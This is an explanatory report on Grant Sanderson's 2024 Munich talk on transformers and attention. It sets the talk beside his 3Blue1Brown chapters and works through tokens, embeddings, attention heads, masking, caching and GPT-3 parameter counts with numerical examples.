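# Grant Sanderson's live talk on transformers and attention

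## The Munich talk: speaker, occasion and recording

"Visualizing transformers and attention" is a lecture about transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It focuses on attention, the operation a transformer uses to adjust its representation of each word to fit the words around it. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, gave the lecture in Munich on 5 July 2024 at Big Techday 24, a one-day technology conference. The recording lasts about 57 minutes, including questions.

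3Blue1Brown is a YouTube channel that explains mathematics through animation. In late 2026 it had about 8.8 million subscribers and 800 million views. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *3Blue1Brown*, put its subscribers at over 6 million in April 2024, three months before the talk. Sanderson writes in *About* that the channel began as a side project at the end of his studies in mathematics and computer science at Stanford. He then made lessons, mostly on multivariable calculus, for Khan Academy, an online teaching nonprofit. The channel has been his main work since the end of 2016, though he has also spent a semester lecturing for MIT. He makes almost all the animations by writing code with his own Python library, Manim. The channel is named after his right eye, which is roughly three quarters blue and one quarter brown.

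### The basic vocabulary

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) defines a language model as a mathematical function that predicts what word comes next in any piece of text. (Justin Sun adapts Sanderson's videos into written lessons.) The function gives every possible next word a probability. To make a chatbot, developers write the opening of a script in which a user talks with an AI assistant, add whatever the user typed, and have the model predict the assistant's first word. The software picks a word, adds it to the script and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can get different answers even though the model's calculations are fixed.

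Those probabilities come from machine learning. Instead of writing out rules, engineers set up a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that tunes them on examples. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, begin with one of the simplest cases, a straight line that predicts the price of a house from its floor area. The line has two parameters, its slope and the height at which it crosses the vertical axis, and training finds the values that best fit the known prices. A neural network is a far bigger formula, with many layers of calculation, each working on the output of the layer before. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose numbers Sanderson uses throughout, has 175 billion parameters.

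These parameters start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. Training software takes a passage of text, withholds the last word, and compares the model's prediction with the actual word. An algorithm called backpropagation then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct word more probable and all the others less so. The software repeats this for trillions of examples. Sanderson and Sun say that at a billion additions and multiplications per second, training the largest models would take well over 100 million years, which is more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations. In a further stage of training, human workers flag unhelpful or problematic answers, which makes the predictor of internet text behave like an assistant.

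The network represents words only as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The list (3, 4) represents the point on graph paper three steps across and four up, or the arrow from the origin to that point. GPT-3 uses lists of 12,288 numbers. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but the arithmetic of points and arrows is the same.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Take a grid with the rows (2, 0, 1) and (−1, 3, 0), and the vector (1, 2, 4). Multiplying each row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives

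- first row: 2·1 + 0·2 + 1·4 = 6
- second row: −1·1 + 3·2 + 0·4 = 5

so the new vector is (6, 5). The six numbers in the grid are parameters, which training sets and which then stay put. The three numbers in the vector are data and change with every input. Sanderson and Sun keep the two apart by color, with parameters in blue or red and data in gray, because a reader of such diagrams easily loses track of which is which. GPT-3's parameters sit in just under 28,000 matrices, and running the model consists mostly of multiplications like the one above. Between them come simple functions of another kind, which bend the result. Without those, any chain of matrix multiplications would collapse into a single one, and the extra layers would add nothing.

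According to *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the transformer first appeared in *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Google. Most earlier language models processed text one word at a time, so each step couldn't start until the previous one had finished. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once. This suits GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, and is a large part of why developers could make language models so big.

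### Big Techday 24

The IT consultancy TNG Technology Consulting holds Big Techday once a year "because it is fun", according to its guide for speakers, *Big Techday Speakerinfo*. The 17th edition took place on a Friday in 2024 at Motorworld Munich, with free entry and food. TNG expected students, members of user groups and of the German computer science society, employees of IT companies and its own staff to attend. The conference language is German, though many invited speakers use English. Speakers choose their own subject and have about 45 minutes, plus about ten for questions, which fits the length of Sanderson's recording.

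About 1,500 guests came. TNG's *Big Techday 24* (2024), a report from the following week, lists 77 speakers and 49 talks and describes the event as the company's biggest so far. The event put a special emphasis on artificial intelligence that year, and Sanderson and Noam Brown, an AI scientist at OpenAI, gave the last two talks of the day. Sanderson turns down most requests to speak, but he had also given the evening talk at the 2023 edition, as TNG's *Big Techday 23* (2023) records.

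The listeners were technically curious people, many of them professional programmers, but there is no reason to think that most of them worked on neural networks. Sanderson could probably assume some familiarity with code and mathematics, but he could not assume that anyone knew what happens inside a transformer.

### The recording and its dates

When Sanderson spoke in Munich, he had already published two of his three chapters on transformers. The chapters belong to his series on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. He began the series in 2017 with lessons on recognizing handwritten digits. According to the contents page, 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, chapter 5 came out on 1 April 2024 and chapter 6 on 7 April. Chapter 7 followed on 31 August, eight weeks after the talk. Chapters 5 and 6 also have other titles, and the contents page lists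 them as "But what is a GPT?" and "Visualizing Attention, a Transformer's Heart".

When Sanderson gave the talk in July, he had not yet published a lesson on multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that sit between the attention steps and the subject of chapter 7. These blocks hold about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or two thirds, according to *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024). Deciphr AI's *Visualizing transformers and attention*, a machine-made summary of the recording, quotes him describing the blocks as extra capacity for general knowledge. It also reports that he mentioned research on how models match athletes to their sports, the example that would open chapter 7.

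Some people may have seen the talk live, since TNG's *Save the Date* announced a livestream of most talks. On 6 September, TNG (2024) published a short post with four takeaways, on attention, the vectors behind it, parallel processing and GPUs. The post ends with a link to the talk, so a recording was probably available by then. In *Visualizing transformers and attention*, Sanderson (2024) dates his own publication of the talk to 20 November, almost eleven weeks later. He put the recording on his second YouTube channel, not on his main one, which has millions of subscribers.

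| | First given or published | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 5, overall structure and word vectors | 1 April 2024 | 27 minutes |
| Chapter 6, attention | 7 April 2024 | 26 minutes |
| Munich talk | 5 July 2024 (Sanderson's upload: 20 November) | about 57 minutes with questions |
| Chapter 7, storage of facts | 31 August 2024 | 23 minutes |
| Museum film | 20 November 2024 | just under 8 minutes |

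The running times of chapters 5 and 6 come from clip.africa's video listing *attention in transformers, visually explained*, and the running time of chapter 7 comes from the course directory Class Central.

### Film, talk and chapters

The talk resurfaced in November because of the film in the last row. On the 20th, the Computer History Museum (2024) in Mountain View, California, opened "Chatbots Decoded: Exploring AI", an exhibit for visitors of high school age and up. The museum had worked with 3Blue1Brown on the film, an animation about large language models, and Sanderson released it online the same day. Saka reproduces the film's description in *A video*. It includes the line "Technical details as a talk", followed by a link to the Munich recording. Sanderson subtitled his mailing-list announcement "And then much less briefly", presumably referring to the longer material.

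At the end of the film *Large Language Models explained briefly*, Sanderson suggests that newcomers continue with either the deep learning series or the talk. He adds that he sometimes prefers "the content I make as a casual talk" to a produced video.

The talk covers attention in much more depth than the film. The film spends only a few sentences on it, explaining that the numbers representing "bank" shift toward the meaning "riverbank" when the context suggests it. The film leaves for later how this shift happens and which matrices produce it, and the talk explains both. The talk differs less from the chapters than their total lengths suggest. The three chapters run to about 76 minutes, but chapters 5 and 6, which cover most of the same ground as the talk, take 53, and Sanderson had about 45 minutes before questions. Most of what the talk leaves out is the detailed account of multilayer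 perceptrons. The chapters also have time for a running count of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, one kind of matrix at a time.

Sanderson can correct a written chapter, and in the text of chapter 7 he acknowledges that a demonstration in the video relied on faulty code. At a talk, the audience can ask about whatever the speaker passed over. In Munich, the questions extended to analog computing and how a transformer handles images.

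Sanderson teaches the same way in both. He advises other people who make mathematics lessons to give examples before general frameworks and never to start with definitions, since the best order for teaching ideas is often very different from the logical one. Chapter 6 follows this advice, opening with a handful of phrases whose meaning depends on context, well before the first matrix appears.

At the end of chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun announced a further chapter on training, including the measure of error that training reduces. The lesson that now follows chapter 7 in the series appeared almost two years later, in July 2026. In *But what is Cross-Entropy?*, Sanderson (2026) asks how much space data takes up when it is compressed using a wrong model of the probabilities. Cross-entropy is also the standard measure of error for language models, so the lesson covers at least that part of the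 planned chapter.

The Munich talk appears to be Sanderson's only known live lecture on transformers from around 2024. His own selection, 3Blue1Brown's *Talks*, consists of the Munich talk, two commencement speeches, a TEDx talk on what makes people engage with mathematics, and an award lecture on how mathematicians communicate. Later university lectures were mainly about geometry, such as the one at Stanford in November 2025 that Stanford's *Videos* lists as "Who cares about high-dimensional spheres?"

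## Explaining the whole model before attention

In Munich, Sanderson outlined a complete language model before he explained how attention works. According to Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes, which follow the recording in order, he began with prediction and tokens, previewed the layers and the training, and then returned to the vectors that represent words. Chapter 5 is organized similarly but covers less about training and more about the model's final step.

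### Predicting one token at a time

The 2017 transformer translated between languages, and developers have since built others that transcribe speech, generate speech or classify images. Sanderson chose the variant behind chatbots, which only predicts what comes next in a text, so the audience has only one task to keep in mind. The same model can write text by repeatedly predicting what might come next and picking one of the options.

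The network's last calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which can be negative or well above 1. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, token i gets the probability

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + …)

where e is about 2.718 and T is a constant called the temperature. The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. For three tokens with the scores 2, 1 and 0:

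| Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 / 11.11 = 66.5% | 2.72 / 5.37 = 50.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 / 11.11 = 24.5% | 1.65 / 5.37 = 30.7% |
| 0 | 1 / 11.11 = 9.0% | 1 / 5.37 = 18.6% |

The ranking stays the same, but at the higher temperature the software picks the least likely token about twice as often. As the temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the top score and the text becomes predictable.

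In the talk, Sanderson introduced temperature informally, as a way to get more natural and creative text, and he seems to have left softmax until he explained attention. Sanderson and Sun put the softmax formula at the end of chapter 5, so readers already know it when they reach attention. The talk's order is easier for a live audience to follow, but it leaves the randomness unexplained for a while.

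### Why tokens and not letters

Sanderson and Sun split the phrase "To date, the cleverest thinker of all time was" into tokens. Most words stay whole, the comma is its own token, and "cleverest" becomes "cle", "ve" and "rest". For the rest of chapter 5 they pretend every token is a word, which keeps the examples readable.

The talk explains in more detail why a model should use tokens instead of single letters. Letters would need only a tiny vocabulary, but they would make every passage longer, and the work in attention grows with the square of the length. If a token averages four characters, a passage of 1,000 tokens has 4,000 characters, and the number of pairs to compare rises from 1 million to 16 million. GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens at a time would cover only about a quarter as much text. A letter also means little by itself, while tokens let the model "jump directly to the meaning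 of words" in the first step, as Sanderson put it.

Whole words have the opposite problem, because no list contains every name, typo and new word. A common compromise is byte pair encoding, which a listener's notes on Sanderson's talk describe. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair. If the training text is "low", "lower" and "lowest", the pair l and o occurs three times, so it becomes "lo". Next, "lo" and w also occur together three times and become "low". "Lowest" now has four pieces instead of six. The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which for GPT-3 is 50,257 tokens.

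### Words as vectors

Each token has an identification number, but the number doesn't represent the token's meaning. As Svozil points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The model therefore uses the number to look up a vector for the token, called its embedding, in a large table. Sanderson justifies using vectors by arguing that machine learning works best when inputs and outputs are real numbers. Training consists of small adjustments, and a small change to a real number has a small effect that an algorithm can measure.

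Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that word embeddings resemble a game of 20 Questions, with features such as animal or vegetable that distinguish one concept from another. In a language model, training sets all the numbers without a person choosing the features, and most of the numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers per token, a third of GPT-3's 12,288. GPT-3's embedding table covers 50,257 tokens, so it has 50,257 × 12,288 = 617,558,016 parameters.

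After training, the vectors for words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Directions can carry meaning too. Sanderson gave the Munich audience the classic example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "woman" and adding the result to "king" gives a vector near "queen". Sanderson and Sun qualify this in chapter 5. In the model they tried, "queen" was somewhat farther off than the analogy suggests, presumably because people don't use the word only for a female king. The analogy worked better with family terms.

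Sanderson and Sun also tested a direction for plurals, which they found by subtracting the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats". They took the dot product of this difference with the vectors for other words. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, as a matrix does with each of its rows. For (3, 4) and (1, 2) it is 3 + 8 = 11, and a positive result means the vectors point in broadly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 12 − 12 = 0, so these vectors are perpendicular. Plural nouns scored consistently higher than singular ones, and the scores rose from "one" through "two" and "three" to "four".

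These tests all used a simple word-vector model. They show that training can produce meaningful directions, but they are weak evidence about the inner layers of GPT-3. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that not every feature has to be a single direction.

### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

If ideas correspond to directions, a model needs many directions that don't interfere with one another. Perpendicular directions are ideal, because adding more of one to a vector doesn't change the vector's dot product with the others. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n of them. Sanderson told his audience that if the directions only have to be almost perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. He returned to the link between high-dimensional geometry and AI in a February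 lecture at UC Santa Cruz (2026).

The exact claim, as given in lecture notes from NYU, is that for a fixed tolerance ε between 0 and 1 and some positive constant c, n dimensions have room for at least e^(cε²n) vectors of length 1 whose dot products with one another all lie between −ε and ε. Because ε is squared in the exponent, halving it means that the same guarantee takes four times as many dimensions.

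A proof needs little more than coin flips:

- Make N vectors, and set each of their n entries to 1/√n or −1/√n at random. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of n random signs, so it is usually close to 0.
- By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it falls outside the tolerance is at most 2e^(−ε²n/2).
- There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so on average fewer than N²e^(−ε²n/2) of them are bad. With N = ½e^(ε²n/2), that is fewer than N/2.
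- Remove one vector from each bad pair. At least ¼e^(ε²n/2) vectors remain, and every remaining pair is within the tolerance.

For angles between 85 and 95 degrees, ε is about 0.087. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions the formula then guarantees about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ vectors.

Chapter 7 repeats the claim, and its video adds a demonstration that went wrong. Sanderson took 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran a program that nudged them apart. In the plot, every angle seemed to lie between 89 and 91 degrees. Sanderson and Sun explain in the written chapter that the code barely penalized pairs with dot products near 1 or −1, and that such pairs were at the edges of the plot, where they were easy to miss. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions* (Luisto, 2025) gives the same diagnosis: the program minimized the average overlap and so left strong outliers.

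Sanderson now thinks, correctly, that the result he showed is impossible. By the Welch bound, a standard inequality, any N vectors of length 1 in n dimensions include a pair whose dot product has an absolute value of at least √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))). For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions that is 0.0995, so some pair must be at least 5.7 degrees away from perpendicular. A plot could conceal this. For example, if the vectors form 100 bundles of 100, each along a different perpendicular axis, 99% of the pairs are exactly perpendicular and only 1% are parallel.

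The correction also includes estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder. He estimates that 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors at 85 degrees, probably more than 10¹⁷, and that the range from 89 to 91 degrees only gets interesting above 250,000 dimensions. The coin-flip argument confirms the first estimate but suggests the second is too pessimistic, since it guarantees about a million vectors at those angles in 100,000 dimensions.

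Yoder's longer article drew criticism in lawrenceyan's Hacker News thread *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*. The commenter cgadski found a key graph's labels inconsistent and suspected an absurd extrapolation from a measurement on just two vectors, but still stated the exponential law as a known fact.

In smaller spaces the gain is more modest. Luisto used several methods to spread vectors as far apart as possible. These are the best results for 8,000 vectors, with the angles worked out from the overlaps:

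| Dimensions | Largest overlap (dot product at length 1) | Closest angle to parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.498 | 60.2° |
| 128 | 0.246 | 75.8° |
| 512 | 0.103 | 84.1° |
| 768 | 0.082 | 85.3° |
| 2,048 | 0.053 | 87.0° |

So a space of 768 dimensions, the size used in a small language model, has room for at least ten times as many nearly perpendicular directions as exactly perpendicular ones. Sanderson and Sun attribute this to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about moving points into fewer dimensions while roughly keeping their distances. The lemma is stronger than this problem requires, and as a result it guarantees few vectors. Luisto calculates that applying it directly to 768 dimensions with a tolerance of one third guarantees only about 13.

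The talk's claim therefore still holds, and the faulty demonstration affects only an illustration from chapter 7. But the claim is only about how many directions are available. Svozil stresses that it does not prove that a trained model uses them all, and that small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. If k features of similar strength are active in d dimensions and their overlaps are random, the typical error in reading one of them is about √(k/d). In GPT-3's space, that is 9% for 100 active features and 29% for 1,000. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, a 2026 mathematical analysis, shows that a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read them out by simple weighted sums.

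The vectors for whole tokens, however, are not close to perpendicular. Luisto compared all pairs of token embeddings in several models and found an average overlap of 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Each token probably combines many of the underlying directions, and related words should overlap anyway.

### The layers and the storage of facts

A token's embedding from the table is the same wherever the token occurs, but its meaning can depend on context. Chapter 5 uses the example of "model", which means one thing after "machine learning" and another after "fashion". The attention blocks move this contextual information between vectors, and the multilayer perceptrons process each vector separately. Sanderson told his audience that attention supplies the context a prediction needs, while the perceptrons add general knowledge. The two kinds of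 block alternate, with 96 of each in GPT-3, and each adds its result to its input vectors.

At the end, a final matrix computes the scores for the next token from the last vector alone. Sanderson and Sun imagine a passage that mentions Harry Potter and ends with "least favorite Professor". To make "Snape" likely, the layers must have brought the earlier clues into the vector for "Professor".

In Munich, Sanderson only previewed the example of athletes and their sports, including Michael Jordan and basketball. He and Sun work through it in Chapter 7, where they assume three nearly perpendicular directions, for the first name Michael, the last name Jordan and basketball. They also assume that attention has already added the information from "Michael" to the vector for "Jordan". The block then takes three steps.

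1. A matrix multiplies the vector. One of its rows is the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions, so its dot product is 2 for Michael Jordan, 1 for Michael Phelps and 0 for someone with neither name. The block then adds a fixed number, here −1, which gives 1, 0 and −1.
2. A simple function replaces negative numbers with 0. The results are now 1, 0 and 0, and only the full name gives a positive value. This value is what researchers call a neuron.
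3. A second matrix multiplies the list of neurons. The column for this neuron is the basketball direction, so the block adds basketball to the vector for Michael Jordan and nothing to the other two.

Without the second step, the block would subtract basketball from the vector of anyone with neither name. GPT-3 has 49,152 such neurons per block, four times the length of its vectors. The two matrices have 2 × 49,152 × 12,288 parameters, or about 1.2 billion per block, which gives the 116 billion mentioned earlier across all 96 blocks.

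The example comes from research that a Google DeepMind group posted in December 2023. The group studied where a language model stores facts such as an athlete's sport and concluded that they seem to be stored in the multilayer perceptrons, though it did not work out the full mechanism. The result supports the division of labor that Sanderson described in Munich, but it does not show that any model has a Michael Jordan neuron.

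Sanderson and Sun doubt that real models are this tidy. The evidence suggests that single neurons rarely stand for one feature. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature then shows up as a pattern across many neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, try to separate these patterns with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Sanderson and Sun suggest that superposition might also explain why larger models improve so much. This is plausible, but the geometry alone can't establish it.

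### Lowering the cost

The talk covers training in more detail than the three chapters, which leave most of the subject for later. In Munich, Sanderson explained that training aims to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. If that probability is 90%, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69 and at 1% it is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Logarithms also turn the probability of a whole passage, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum.

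In the earlier example of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the model gave the second token a probability of 24.5% at temperature 1. If that was the true token, the loss is 1.41. Calculus shows that the loss falls fastest if the true token's score rises in proportion to 1 − 0.245 and the other scores fall in proportion to their own probabilities. Changing the scores by exactly these amounts gives 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, which raises the true token's probability to 55% and lowers the loss to 0.60.

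Real training changes the scores only by adjusting the parameters that produce them, and it does so in much smaller steps. Sanderson compared this to "taking little steps downhill" on a surface, where each parameter is a direction of movement and the height is the cost. He also warned that knowing this procedure is very different from knowing what the trained network does. Engineers design the network and choose the cost function, but the network's behavior comes from billions of adjustments that nobody planned individually.

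This stage needs no human labels because the next token in any text serves as the correct answer. In the talk, Sanderson described fine-tuning with human feedback as coming after this stage. Since the talk, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems and code. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Chatbots still write by predicting and sampling tokens, but learning to predict the next token in existing text is now only part of their training.

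## Explaining attention step by step

Sanderson explained attention in Munich with the phrase "fluffy blue creature", which he and Sun also use in chapter 6. The vector for "creature" starts as the generic one from the embedding table. After the attention step, it should represent a fluffy blue creature. The model therefore has to compute which other words are relevant to "creature" and how each should change that word's vector.

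Before introducing the details, Sanderson added that every operation had to be "expressed in the language of matrix multiplication", because GPUs can do a great deal of it in parallel.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head has a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix. It multiplies each token's vector E by all three:

- query: q = W_Q E
- key: k = W_K E
- value: v = W_V E

The query represents the kind of information that would help update the token. The key determines which queries the token matches, and the value is what the token contributes when there is a match. Sanderson compared the query matrix to letting "each word ask a question". For "creature", the question might be whether any adjectives come before it, and the keys of "fluffy" and "blue" would match it. Training sets all three matrices, so nobody writes such questions into the model.

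A small example, with numbers invented for this report, shows the whole calculation. Suppose embeddings have three entries, one each for animal, fluffy and blue, while queries and keys have two entries. W_Q has the rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), W_K has the rows (0, 1.5, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and W_V has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2).

| Token | Embedding | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
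| fluffy | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| blue | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| creature | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they align. For the query of "creature", the scores are

- with "fluffy": 2·1.5 + 0·0 = 3
- with "blue": 2·1 + 0·1 = 2
- with "creature" itself: 2·0 + 0·1 = 0

### From scores to an updated vector

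To turn the scores into weights, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, and then applies softmax. Here d is 2 and √2 is about 1.41, so the scores become 2.12, 1.41 and 0, and softmax turns them into the weights 0.620, 0.306 and 0.074.

Chapter 6 mentions the division only as a detail that helps numerical stability, but Vaswani and colleagues give a fuller reason. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the number of entries. GPT-3's keys have 128 entries, so a typical score would be around √128, or 11.3. If two scores differed by that much, softmax would give one about 82,000 times the weight of the other. After the division, it would give only 2.7 times the weight. When one weight is nearly 1 and the rest nearly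 0, small changes to the scores hardly affect the result, so training gets almost no indication of what to adjust. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done worse than another scoring method when keys were long.

The head now adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight:

0.620·(0, 2, 0) + 0.306·(0, 0, 2) + 0.074·(0, 0, 0) = (0, 1.24, 0.61)

It adds this change to the old vector for "creature", which gives (1, 1.24, 0.61). The new vector still represents an animal, but one that is fluffy and fairly blue. When asked about the stability of deep networks, Sanderson said that each layer is "adding to whatever there was before" and doesn't produce something entirely new.

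For all tokens at once, Vaswani and colleagues write

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold one token's query, key or value per row. Chapter 6 puts one token in each column, so the product becomes KᵀQ and softmax runs down the columns. The calculation is the same.

The wording differs too, which is more likely to confuse people who go on to other sources. In the talk and in chapter 6, "fluffy" attends to "creature". In the 2017 paper and most later work, a token attends to the tokens it draws information from, so "creature" attends to "fluffy".

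This calculation doesn't depend on word order. If "blue" came before "fluffy", the sum would be the same, so a query about adjectives in front of a noun can work only if the vectors also contain positions. Sanderson and Sun say that they do, but leave the method for later. Vaswani and colleagues add a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding. They also tried position vectors set by training, which GPT-3 uses, and got nearly identical results.

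### Masking

"Creature" comes last in the phrase, so it can draw on both adjectives. "Fluffy" must not draw on "blue", because during training the model predicts the next token at every position in a passage. If each word is one token, "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" provides seven predictions, starting with what follows "A" and then what follows "A fluffy". A full GPT-3 passage of 2,048 tokens provides 2,047 in a single run. If information could flow from later tokens to earlier ones, the vector for "fluffy" might already contain the answer "blue".

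The software prevents this by replacing every score that involves a later token with minus infinity before it applies softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, those tokens get no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. In the small case, the weights are:

| Token to update | Weight on "fluffy" | Weight on "blue" | Weight on "creature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| fluffy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
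| blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| creature | 0.620 | 0.306 | 0.074 |

The query for "blue" is (0, 0), which matches nothing in particular, but its weights must still add up to 1. They split evenly, so "blue" picks up some irrelevant fluffiness. A trained head could avoid this by giving most of the weight to a token whose value is close to zero. Sanderson and Sun ask what the query matrix does to words other than nouns and answer "Who knows".

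Not every transformer needs a mask. In the 2017 translation model, the part that processes the source sentence lets each word use information from all the others, because the whole sentence is available from the start.

### Long passages and caching

The grid of weights has one row and one column per token, so a text twice as long needs a grid four times as large. Sanderson correctly called this growth quadratic, and a listener's notes on the talk also describe it correctly. Deciphr AI's notes quote him but then wrongly add that computational demands rise "exponentially", which would mean that every additional token multiplied the work by a fixed factor.

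At GPT-3's size, the grid still took only a small share of the computation. For the last token of a full passage, comparing its query with 2,048 keys and adding up 2,048 values takes about 50 million multiplications per layer, while the layer's matrices take 1.8 billion. The two would be equal at about 74,000 tokens. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) likewise concludes that restricting attention saves negligible computation in models with more than 100 billion parameters, at least at the text lengths common at the time.

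GPT-3 did restrict attention in some layers, which chapter 6 doesn't mention. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, full attention layers alternate with layers in which each token draws only on a band of nearby tokens. This doesn't change the parameter counts in chapter 6, because the restricted layers still compute a key and a value for every token, as *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) points out.

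The talk also covers caching, another subject missing from chapter 6. A naive program would process the whole text again for each new token, which Sanderson noted involves "a lot of redundancy". Because of the mask, a new token can't change the vectors before it, so each layer's keys and values for the earlier tokens stay the same. The software stores them and computes a query, key and value only for the new token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this cuts the comparisons between queries and keys from about 167 million per head to about 500,000. This kind of caching would not work without masking, though Sanderson and Sun write that masking matters less when a model runs as a chatbot.

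Caching saves computation but uses more memory. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. At two bytes per number, this takes 4.7 megabytes per token, or 9.7 gigabytes for a passage of the maximum length. A passage of 128,000 tokens would need about 600 gigabytes.

### A smaller value matrix

The value matrix in the small case turns an embedding of three numbers into a change of three numbers. A matrix of this kind in GPT-3 would need 12,288² = 150,994,944 parameters per head, exactly 96 times the 12,288 × 128 = 1,572,864 in a query or key matrix. Sanderson rounded this to "almost 100 times as many parameters".

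GPT-3 therefore splits the value matrix into two factors. The first reduces the embedding to 128 numbers, and the second expands those back to 12,288. Together they have about 3.1 million parameters, one forty-eighth as many as the full matrix. As a result, all the changes one head can make lie in a space of at most 128 dimensions.

The invented value matrix can be split this way because it doesn't use the animal entry. A first matrix can keep the other two entries, and a second can double them and put them back in place. At this size the split takes 12 numbers instead of 9. A split reduces the total only when the middle step has fewer than half as many numbers as the embedding.

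In Chapter 6, Sanderson calls the factors "value down" and "value up" and notes that these names are unconventional. "Attention Is All You Need" uses "value matrix" only for the first. It joins the short outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies them by a single output matrix. This is equivalent because each head's output is multiplied only by its own slice of that matrix, which is that head's "value up" factor.

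### Many heads and many layers

Adjectives aren't the only words that change the meaning of other words. In Sanderson and Sun's examples, "they crashed the" affects the likely shape of the car that follows, and "wizard" makes it more likely that "Harry" is Harry Potter. A single head produces one weighted average per token, so a model runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds all their changes to the token's vector.

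| GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 12,288 × 128 | 1,572,864 |
| One head | 4 matrices | 6,291,456 |
| One attention block | 96 heads | 603,979,776 |
| All attention blocks | 96 layers | 57,982,058,496 |

The total is about a third of GPT-3's parameters.

Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while keeping the amount of computation constant. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The model scored 24.9 with one head, 25.8 with either 8 or 16, and 25.4 with 32. Using several heads helped modestly, but using too many, each with very short keys, lowered the score slightly.

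Unlike extra heads in the same layer, a second layer computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that the first has already updated, so the fluffiness added to "creature" in the first layer can then reach later words. Sanderson described the context itself as "becoming richer" from layer to layer.

### Matrix multiplication and scale

Sanderson organized the talk around why transformers suit GPUs. He raised the question in his opening minutes, with a remark about Nvidia's market value, and returned to it after explaining attention heads and layers. He argued that scale alone often improves a model, but is practical only if the hardware can do most of the computation in parallel. Attention allows this because it can process tokens simultaneously instead of one after another.

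The 2017 paper supports the middle of this argument well. Attention already existed, but it was usually added to recurrent networks, a common earlier design. A recurrent layer needs 2,048 consecutive steps to process 2,048 tokens, while the number of steps in an attention layer doesn't depend on the length. Vaswani and colleagues also chose dot products over an alternative that scores each pair with a small neural network, because optimized code for matrix multiplication made dot products much faster. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation. The best earlier combination of models had scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much computation. OpenAI also considered hardware when designing GPT-3, choosing its exact dimensions partly to spread the work evenly across GPUs.

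The claim about scale needs other evidence, since the larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" had only 213 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 800 times as many. Parallelism speeds up training and the reading of a prompt, but a chatbot still has to generate its response one token at a time.

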